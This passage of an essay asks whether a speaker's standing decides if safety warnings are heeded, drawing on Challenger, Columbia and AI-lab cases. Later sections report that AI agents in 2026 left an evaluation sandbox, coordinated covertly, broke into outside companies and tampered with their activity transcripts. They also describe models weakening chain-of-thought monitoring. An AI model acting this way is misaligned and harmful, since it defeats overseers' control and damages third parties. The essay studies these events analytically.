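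That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organization. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure, but not the new group building Meta's most advanced models. Those laid off included Yuandong Tian, a FAIR research director who had published mathematical analyses of how networks learn. In November, LeCun announced that he would leave to start his own company.

The fact that LeCun ended up working for an entrepreneur without a degree does not clearly show a defeat for theory, because in the alchemy dispute he had defended methods that worked without a theory. Meta also dismissed infrastructure staff, which it would have had less reason to do if it simply preferred engineers to scientists.

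LeCun mainly disagreed about what to build. He thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence and that AI should learn how the physical world works, largely from video. FAIR had run large experiments on this idea. Its V-JEPA 2 model, released in June 2025, trained on more than a million hours of video by predicting missing parts in an abstract form instead of pixel by pixel. Researchers used it to plan simple robot movements. Wang's new group also wanted to train big neural networks, but on different things.

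Part of LeCun's case against language models did rest on theory. He argued that if each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1% and n at 500, P is only about 0.7%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Newer models often correct mistakes in their reasoning, and they solve hard problems using far more than 500 tokens. Meta's leaders could therefore have rejected the argument because its assumptions were wrong, without thinking less of theory.

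They also had a commercial reason to hurry, because Llama 4, the language model Meta released in April 2025, had disappointed many developers. Zuckerberg gave power to people who had built successful language models or supplied the data for them. LeCun, whose research program would take years to produce a competing product, lost influence. A theorist who could make the next language model cheaper to train might have done well in the new organization.

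### Rising without improving a model

The person who comes closest to having reached the top through pure theory is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who became its chief AGI scientist. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg developed a definition of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

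The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, and simple ones count for more. Nobody can calculate K in general, so a lab can't use the formula to grade or improve a model. But it gave a precise meaning to the goal that Legg and two others set for DeepMind when they started it in 2010. Legg, like Kaplan and Yang, was a founder, so he didn't need a manager to promote him for his theory.

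Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, leads its research into why models behave as they do. Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* describes him as a college dropout. He is known more for explaining neural networks than for improving their performance, so a researcher can earn great respect at a frontier lab by explaining how models work. But he and his team find their explanations by experimenting on existing models, which isn't possible for someone who reasons about models that nobody has built.

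Paul Christiano, whom MATS used as an example of a Connector, has a doctorate in theoretical computer science and led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. He also helped develop training from human feedback, which made models much more useful. In 2021 he left to concentrate on theoretical questions about alignment at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. He chose to leave, so his departure doesn't show that OpenAI would have refused to promote him for theoretical work.

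None of these people rose at a frontier lab through theory that left its models unchanged. Only Pachocki clearly rose from researcher to the top of such a lab, and he had led projects that produced its most important systems. Labs keep much of their research secret, so outsiders would probably never hear about it if a lab had promoted a theorist for showing that an expensive plan would fail.

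## How can a speaker's standing decide whether a warning is heard?

A lab could employ few theorists, promote hardly any of them, and still take their warnings seriously. Standing affects safety only if it changes what happens between a person noticing a danger and a manager deciding what to do about it. A person with low standing might keep quiet, or replace the real concern with one that listeners find easier to accept. Listeners might also give the warning too little weight, or settle the matter in a meeting that the person doesn't attend.

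Researchers have found examples of all of these, but mostly in restaurants, psychology experiments and the American space program. Their work shows how a speaker's standing can keep a warning from being heard, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in an AI lab.

### Keeping quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to withhold information about potential problems. They focused on beliefs shared across a workforce more than on individual timidity. Employees see what happens to a colleague who speaks up, talk about it, and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

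Their article proposed a model but did not test it. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* reported that 85% of the working MBA students interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. One such occasion in a career was enough to count, so the figure is less striking than it looks. In a survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

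Milliken and two colleagues also interviewed 40 employees at knowledge companies, most of whom had concerns they had not raised with their supervisors. According to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015), the third most common reason for staying silent was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. Even a theorist who has nothing to fear may stop raising a subject for this reason if colleagues always ask for an experiment that nobody can run yet.

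In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) found that employees of a restaurant chain spoke up more under managers who seemed open to suggestions. They first asked 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts to describe their general manager's behavior and how freely they spoke up. They then followed 223 shift managers over ten months, using ratings from the general managers. Openness predicted speaking up more consistently than an inspiring leadership style did, after the researchers controlled for employees' personalities and other characteristics.

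This was a correlation, and people who like to speak up may also be quicker to see a manager as open. But if openness does encourage people to speak up, a theorist with little prestige might still speak freely to an open manager.

Other evidence counts against the idea that low standing keeps people quiet. Detert, Burris and David Harrison collected data from 439 full-time employees and found no difference by gender, education or income in how much they withheld, according to someselectedstories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*. But education and income are only rough proxies for colleagues' respect, and a theorist at a frontier lab is probably well educated and well paid.

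### Discounting the speaker

People working on a shared task quickly form expectations about who will be useful. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1972) explains how people base these expectations on characteristics such as age, race, gender and education, even when these have nothing to do with the task. High-status members then speak more and get more attention and better evaluations. The expectations tend to be self-confirming, because someone who rarely gets to speak has few chances to prove the others wrong.

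James Moore tested part of this idea in a 1968 experiment. He showed junior college students ambiguous patterns of black and white rectangles and asked them which color covered more area. Each student made a first choice, learned what a partner had supposedly chosen, and then made a final choice. Moore told some students that their partner was from Stanford and others that their partner was in high school. Students stuck with their own answers more often when they thought they were disagreeing with a high school student, even though a Stanford education doesn't train people for this task.

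An earlier study of American bomber crews is more relevant to whether people heed a correct warning. E. Paul Torrance gave problems to crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. The crews nearly always adopted the right answer when the pilot had it, but rejected it much more often when the gunner did.

At an AI lab, someone who trained a famous model could get the same deference as the pilot. Some of it would be reasonable, since that person probably knows more about what goes wrong in training. Deferring would be a mistake only on questions where that experience doesn't help, such as whether a proof is valid.

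People may also defer to a speaker less because of the speaker's status than because they belong to the same group. *Effects of Group Status and Identity Alignment on Social Influence* (Beavan, 2024) contrasts status characteristics theory with social identity theory, which explains deference by shared group membership. In a lab where most people run experiments, both theories predict that experimenters will have more influence than theorists. Their predictions differ for a lab full of theorists, where a visiting engineer would lose influence if group membership mattered most.

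The content of a warning can also count against it. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, Burris (2012) distinguished suggestions that challenge existing practice from those that support it. One of his three studies used data from 281 restaurants. He found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas. A warning nearly always challenges somebody's plan, so managers may penalize even a respected engineer for giving one.

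### What a discount does to a decision

Suppose that 5% of a lab's plans contain a serious hazard. A theorist who reviews them gives a warning about 60% of the hazardous plans and, mistakenly, about 20% of the safe ones. If H means that a plan is hazardous and W that the theorist warns about it, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | W) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 13.6%

Among 1,000 plans, the theorist would correctly warn about 30 and raise 190 false alarms. Most of the warnings would be wrong, but each would still be a reason to think a hazard nearly three times as likely as it seemed before.

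Now suppose that a manager thinks less of the theorist, and assumes warnings about 30% of hazardous plans and 25% of safe ones. The same warning then gives

P(H | W) = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.2525 ≈ 5.9%

If the hazard would do ten times as much harm as the delay needed to avoid it, delaying is worthwhile whenever the hazard's probability is above 10%. A manager who trusted the theorist's true record would delay, but this one goes ahead. This manager listened, updated in the right direction and acted consistently, and so would probably not recognize that a warning had been ignored. Raising the manager's estimate above 10% would take five independent warnings, each as reliable as the manager believes this one to be, and colleagues repeating the same argument would not be independent.

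But if 30% and 25% are the theorist's true rates, the manager is right to discount the warning, and a delay would waste money. The manager's low opinion is a bias only if the theorist's record is better than the manager thinks. Averted failures are hard to prove, so the manager may have no record to consult and may rely on reputation instead. The manager might then assume rates of 60% and 20% for an engineer who is no more reliable than the theorist.

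If the theorist becomes discouraged and raises only half as many warnings, they will cover 30% of hazardous plans and 10% of safe ones. A warning still implies a 13.6% chance of a hazard, but the lab now gets no warning about 35 of the 50 hazardous plans, up from 20. A manager who doesn't know that the theorist is holding back will think a plan without a warning has a 2.6% chance of being hazardous, when the real figure is 3.9%.

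### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at Kennedy Space Center to fall into the low twenties Fahrenheit before the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in sections, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. When a booster ignited, its joints opened slightly, and the rings had to close the gap within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to do this in time. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

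Boisjoly had been worried for months. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he had asked for a team to work on the joint and warned that without one, Thiokol might lose a flight along with the launch pad.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains testimony from most of the people involved in the events that followed. Thiokol's engineers presented their case to NASA by telephone at 8:45 that evening, using charts prepared in a few hours. Their main evidence came from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease as black as coal, in one case around 110 degrees of the joint's circumference.

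Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. NASA's representatives asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. He also had data from two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F,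 though not in a real joint.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. By Boisjoly's account, both men stopped when they saw that they weren't convincing the managers, and no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

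### The burden of proof

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Rogers Commission that the roles had switched that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he realized this only several days later.

The switch mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. With inconclusive data, the shuttle stays on the ground if a launch requires good evidence that the seals will work, but it can launch if a delay requires good evidence that they will fail.

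Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, saw that the engineers could never have met the second standard. The boosters had six joints of this kind, and five of them held, so the engineers could not have proved that the cold would make them all fail. They could have shown at most that failure was much more likely, and nobody had agreed how likely it had to be to stop a launch.

The engineers might have shown the link between cold and O-ring damage better. The commission later compared all the earlier flights and found heat damage to O-rings on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty launched at 66°F or above. Flights without damage were essential to this comparison. The statistician Edward Tufte blamed the engineers for not using more convincing graphics. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* examines that charge by asking what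 data the engineers had and what they could have known.

NASA's analysts had also missed a pattern in the O-ring trouble. It had appeared in only one field joint during the first nine flights, but on more than half of the later missions. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that if anyone had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

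The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. For years, engineers and managers at both organizations had found unexpected damage to the O-rings, studied it, and decided it was acceptable. Each decision made the next one easier, a process she called the normalization of deviance. On the night of the teleconference, she argued, the managers applied their organization's usual rules for technical arguments, which favored numbers and gave little weight to an experienced engineer's reading of a photograph. After the accident, NASA officials defended themselves in similar terms, telling investigators that the engineers' data "didn't hold together," the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

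Boisjoly and Thompson were experienced engineers who knew the seals well, not theorists whom practical people looked down on, and NASA discussed their company's evidence for about two hours. They had standing as engineers but lacked the kind of evidence their listeners accepted. Boisjoly was reasoning from the physics of rubber about conditions in which no shuttle had flown. Someone who warns about an AI system that nobody has built is also reasoning about untested conditions. The prestige a respected engineer has earned through other work may not make such an argument more convincing.

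NASA's own choices helped determine what evidence engineers could offer. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center argues that managers in the earlier Apollo program stopped estimating the probability of accidents because the answers were so alarming. As a result, he says, the shuttle's designers accepted high and unknown risks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA began experimenting with probabilistic risk analysis only after the accident. If engineers had used it routinely, Boisjoly might have been able to put a rough number on his doubts.

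Other explanations don't depend on the rules of evidence. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The House Committee on Science and Technology blamed the failed communication less than years of poor technical decisions by senior people, who had known about the joints and hadn't fixed them. If the committee was right, listening to Boisjoly the night before the launch would have stopped that flight but left the underlying problem unfixed.

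### Absent from the decision

The people with final authority over the launch didn't take part in the teleconference. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, told the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. Mulloy thought it could be handled at his own level because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. At five the next morning, the two men told the director of Marshall that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it.

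The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, though he said this with hindsight, after seven people had died. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference, and they had no representative on the team that managed the countdown.

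A senior decision-maker who hears only that colleagues have resolved a disagreement can't judge whether they resolved it well. This is a particular problem when a warning rests on an argument. Staff can report a failed test to their superiors as a single number, but an argument may lose the steps that made it convincing when someone shortens it to a sentence.

### Changing the concern to suit the listener

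Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept objecting after his company had changed its recommendation. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that if the O-rings were not reason enough to cancel, there was also ice on the launch pad, and bad weather at sea had forced the booster recovery ships to turn back.

Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, late that night. He told Aldrich that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because the ships would be too far away, but did not mention the O-rings. NASA's launch criteria included an advisory limit on weather in the recovery area but nothing on the temperature of the joints. As a result, Aldrich had not heard about the danger to the crew when he decided to proceed.

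McDonald kept his real concern when he added the others. But the episode shows the risk of looking for an objection that fits the rules, because the listener can answer that objection without addressing the original one. A theorist who fears that future models will deceive their evaluators might ask for an honesty test on a current model, since colleagues know what to do with a test result. If the model passes, they may think they have also addressed the fear about future models.

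Recasting a concern can also improve it. Someone who has to turn a vague worry into a test may discover that the worry was mistaken, or find evidence that convinces people who would never have accepted the argument alone. Recasting does harm when the new version leaves out the important part of the concern.

### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers who studied the film couldn't tell how much damage it had done. According to NASA (2011), the chair of the group analyzing the images asked a shuttle manager whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now reported that this was the first of three separate requests by NASA engineers or managers. The shuttle's managers never obtained the pictures, and Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

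The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam. The team assessing the damage had the right expertise but little direct connection to the managers making decisions, and the safety staff again said almost nothing. The board also found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. They needed pictures to show that the wing was damaged, but they also needed evidence of damage to justify taking the pictures.

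Rank seems to have mattered more here than in the Challenger case. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted the images, wrote a strongly worded email about the refusal but never sent it to the managers responsible. He told ABC News that he had felt too low in the organization to speak up to the head of the mission management team. His explanation is first-hand, but he gave it after the accident, and it concerns his formal rank more than his colleagues' respect for him.

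### Ethics workers in technology companies

NASA's engineers at least had established procedures for objecting to a launch. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) studied people whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development at technology companies. They found that companies had AI ethics policies but often didn't put them into practice. The workers had to depend on "influence and charismatic authority rather than formal structure" in organizations that put products and their performance metrics first.

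People who raised ethical concerns found it hard to express them in the numbers their companies used to reward employees. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they needed to get anything done. Speaking up often carried a high personal risk, which could be greatest for those from marginalized backgrounds.

The study was qualitative, so it can't show how common these problems are, and its subjects were not necessarily theorists or employees of frontier labs. Companies may also have resisted the subjects because ethics reviews delayed products, regardless of who requested the reviews. But a theorist without a working demonstration is in a similar position, since a warning about future systems doesn't improve any current metric and may delay a release.

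A persuasive person can sometimes overcome these obstacles, but their influence ends when they leave the company. OpenAI's Superalignment team may have found this after Ilya Sutskever left.

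## What happened to theoretical safety concerns inside the labs?

Nobody has investigated a frontier lab as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission investigated the Challenger launch. Most of what outsiders know about warnings inside the labs comes from people who resigned or signed open letters, and from executives who published their own views. Employees whose managers listened had less reason to speak publicly about their concerns, so the public cases may make the labs look less attentive than they are.

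### Practical and theoretical risks at OpenAI

In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), Calvin French-Owen wrote that more people worked on safety at the company than its critics' writing might suggest. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and political bias. He saw less attention to "theoretical ones (intelligence explosion, power-seeking)", though he was sure some staff worked on those. OpenAI published little of its safety work, which he thought was a mistake, so outsiders can't check his impression of the balance between practical and theoretical work.

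French-Owen was describing priorities, not rejected warnings. Hundreds of millions of people were using OpenAI's products, some for medical advice or therapy. A company in that position might assign most of its safety staff to harms that could happen this week and think no less of the people who study future systems.

In an online discussion of French-Owen's account, an OpenAI researcher who worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) said they had never met resistance to publishing such work, but expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment research that seemed most important in the long run. Colleagues saw it as an advantage if safety research also made models more capable, and the company rewarded people more for putting something into use than for writing papers. After another participant said they had met resistance on several projects at OpenAI,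 the researcher conceded that other people had probably been less lucky.

Few insiders have said so plainly that long-term safety work makes a person less respected. But that work includes experiments, so the researcher may have been describing a preference for useful results rather than a low opinion of theory. An engineer who ran large experiments that mattered only for future systems might lose respect in the same way.

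### A forecaster leaves

Daniel Kokotajlo fits the definition of a theorist better than most public critics of a lab. He left a doctoral program in philosophy to work on AI, and in 2021 he published a year-by-year scenario of how it might develop up to 2026. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He reached these figures by reasoning from trends, since no experiment could confirm them.

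Kokotajlo says he told Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and that Altman said he agreed but not much changed. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when AGI arrived.

This is Kokotajlo's side of a private conversation. OpenAI did announce the Superalignment team in July 2023, though it reportedly never gave the team the promised compute. If his account is right, Kokotajlo had enough standing to get a hearing from the chief executive, who did not dispute his argument. Altman may still have given the argument too little weight because it came from Kokotajlo. But a shift to safety would have taken researchers and chips away from new models, and Altman might have been unwilling to do that whoever proposed it.

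Two months after resigning, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked the companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to retaliate against people who went public if that failed.

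The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, while no law covered many of the risks that worried them. This gap is widest for theoretical concerns. A lab breaks no law by training a model whose successor might be dangerous, so an employee who worries about this has no violation to report.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and said employees already had an anonymous hotline. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI had withheld their names, so they evidently expected negative consequences for signing. These could have been legal or professional, and would have applied to engineers and theorists alike.

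### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity evaluations, each to be done in isolation from the others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recount how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity.

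*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on the evaluation and also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had discovered and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. That month, Anthropic published an investigation of three incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations.

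Theorists had argued for years that a capable system might evade its overseers if that helped it reach a goal. The labs now had examples of this, and some responses were quick. OpenAI deactivated the research model involved and restricted access to it. Altman told an interviewer that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. He also said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

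The incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed that agents could cooperate to get around restrictions, which makes it more worrying to give such agents the job of building their successors. The incidents did not show that AI could rapidly improve itself, so the case for an intelligence explosion still needs further argument.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made such an argument in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing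 automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi cites a count from the first evening that compares the number of signatories at each company with the number of its employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

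The total had reached 1,224 by the next day, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 in early August. The percentages understate support among researchers if the LinkedIn figures include sales and office staff. Nobody has published how many signatories were engineers, scientists or theorists.

Most of the prominent signatories had built or managed successful AI systems, so if they struggled to get a hearing, it wasn't for lack of technical standing. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did his colleagues Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jan Leike (who had moved there from OpenAI) and Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent. Shengjia Zhao of Meta and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed.

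OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had already signed it, so the company's endorsement hardly tested whether its leaders would listen. The request was also easy for companies to accept because it called for government action and required no immediate sacrifice from them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the signatories had softened their message. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because more people would sign a vaguer statement. The ambiguity also let readers agree with the statement while thinking only about hackers.

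Signatories interpreted it very differently, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any permanent stop. A Google DeepMind safety researcher gave perhaps the clearest theoretical reason for signing. He wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

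### A resignation from pretraining

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He helped train models and was not a theorist, but his warning was theoretical. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, and that he feared a system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

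According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He relied partly on what colleagues had told him. He said that executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private. He also called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots".

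Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead and one of MATS's examples of a Connector, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at ">10%". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported his estimate as under 10%, apparently misreading the symbol. Hubinger later clarified that present AI had little chance of gaining such power. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company referred it to his clarification.

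Scripps News described Coxon as relatively junior and said his post gained attention after Hubinger, a more senior employee, supported it. If that is right, the warning became more credible or more newsworthy when someone of higher standing repeated it. But reporters could also reasonably take the warning more seriously because a current employee's agreement showed that the departing researcher was not alone in his fear.

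Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but believed they had to win the race because others would be less careful. In an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He wrote that many people at OpenAI, by contrast, had not absorbed how much was at stake. French-Owen had a similar impression of OpenAI, but was more approving and had worked mostly on a product.

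Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in raising the company's value by making its technology sound powerful. He had also worked there too briefly to know much about how the company had treated earlier warnings.

### The chief scientist's warning

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that he strongly expected AI's progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. He called for "extreme caution" and said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

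Pachocki based his forecast on "internal results", which he did not describe. His concern about control rested on a more detailed argument. Labs use two main methods to give a model good values, and he thought both could fail as models became more capable:

- Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but it may not apply them in situations that its training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people, he wrote, yet did other things that went against the spirit of their training.
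- Developers can choose training text that encourages good behavior. But if they then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to bend its apparently good reasoning to justify whatever reaches the goal.

OpenAI's main safeguard was to read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. Developers avoided rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself, so that training gave the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that this safeguard was becoming less reliable. Models now mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers had to supervise those messages. The models were also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without written reasoning.

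He joined 21 other authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues, published the same month. His co-authors included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the leading academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper concerns an intelligence explosion in which better software alone compresses years of AI progress into months or less. French-Owen had used an intelligence explosion as an example of a theoretical risk only a year earlier.

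Much of the argument depends on a quantity r, the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the model, software efficiency A grows with the total research done so far, S:

A = Sʳ

Once AI does all the research, the amount of research done each month is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^((r − 1)/r)

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and progress continues at the same rate. If r is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows, and progress slows. If r is 1.5, the exponent is one third, so progress is ten times as fast once software has become a thousand times as efficient.

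Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way. But they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an explosion, and they had no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it down. They also say that automation had not yet raised productivity enough to start one.

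An intelligence explosion is still a theoretical safety concern, because nobody has observed one. The authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, had more measurements than Kokotajlo had in 2024, but they also drew on work he co-wrote after quitting the company in protest. They cite *AI 2027*, a scenario, and a 2026 plan for slowing AI development, which they use to discuss how countries could verify and enforce limits.

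Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, the technology he was warning about, because the company saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

### New evidence or more senior speakers?

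The concern may have become respectable because the evidence improved. Kokotajlo resigned before 1,200 agents escaped a test together. The evidence that AI could automate research had also grown stronger. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI, with only high-level human supervision, completed 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Altman's remarks also fit this explanation, since he said one incident had affected him in a way no earlier breach had.

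Or the concern may have gained respect because people like Pachocki and Amodei were now expressing it. Readers of Pachocki's essay had to take his internal results on trust, and many would do so because he had led the development of GPT-4. They would not have trusted a forecaster on the governance team as much. Senior people can also have better evidence, because they see more of the lab's secret results. This makes it hard to separate the effect of their standing from the effect of what they know.

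High standing does not seem to have been enough to get safety concerns acted on without strong evidence. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when his Superalignment team first had trouble getting the compute it was promised. Pachocki traced his worry to mid-2023, when early results from a project on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague spent that night at the office wondering how to alert others. He became chief scientist in May 2024, but his public call for slowdowns came more than two years later. New evidence can explain that timing, but his title can't, since it hadn't changed.

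The July attack can't explain everything either, because Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked tools to pace AI development deliberately. By then it had figures on how much of its code Claude was writing, so new evidence may have prompted this warning too, but that evidence concerned automation rather than escaping agents.

The most informative case would be someone of low standing who presented strong evidence. Coxon comes closest, but he spoke as he was leaving, and a senior colleague endorsed him almost at once. Internal records could provide better cases. If in 2025 managers had rejected Pachocki's proposals to slow down, then accepted similar ones in August 2026, the evidence would be the more likely reason they changed their minds. If a junior researcher had circulated the same argument and the same logs of the July attack, but managers acted only after Pachocki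 repeated them, his standing would be the more likely reason they acted. OpenAI has published no such records.

### Race, secrecy and disagreement

Commercial pressure can stop a lab from acting on a warning that everyone there believes. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. A lab that races while its rival slows gains 4, and the rival gains 1. Whatever the other lab does, each gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 2. Giving theorists more prestige wouldn't change these payoffs. This problem is called the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that term to describe the labs' position.

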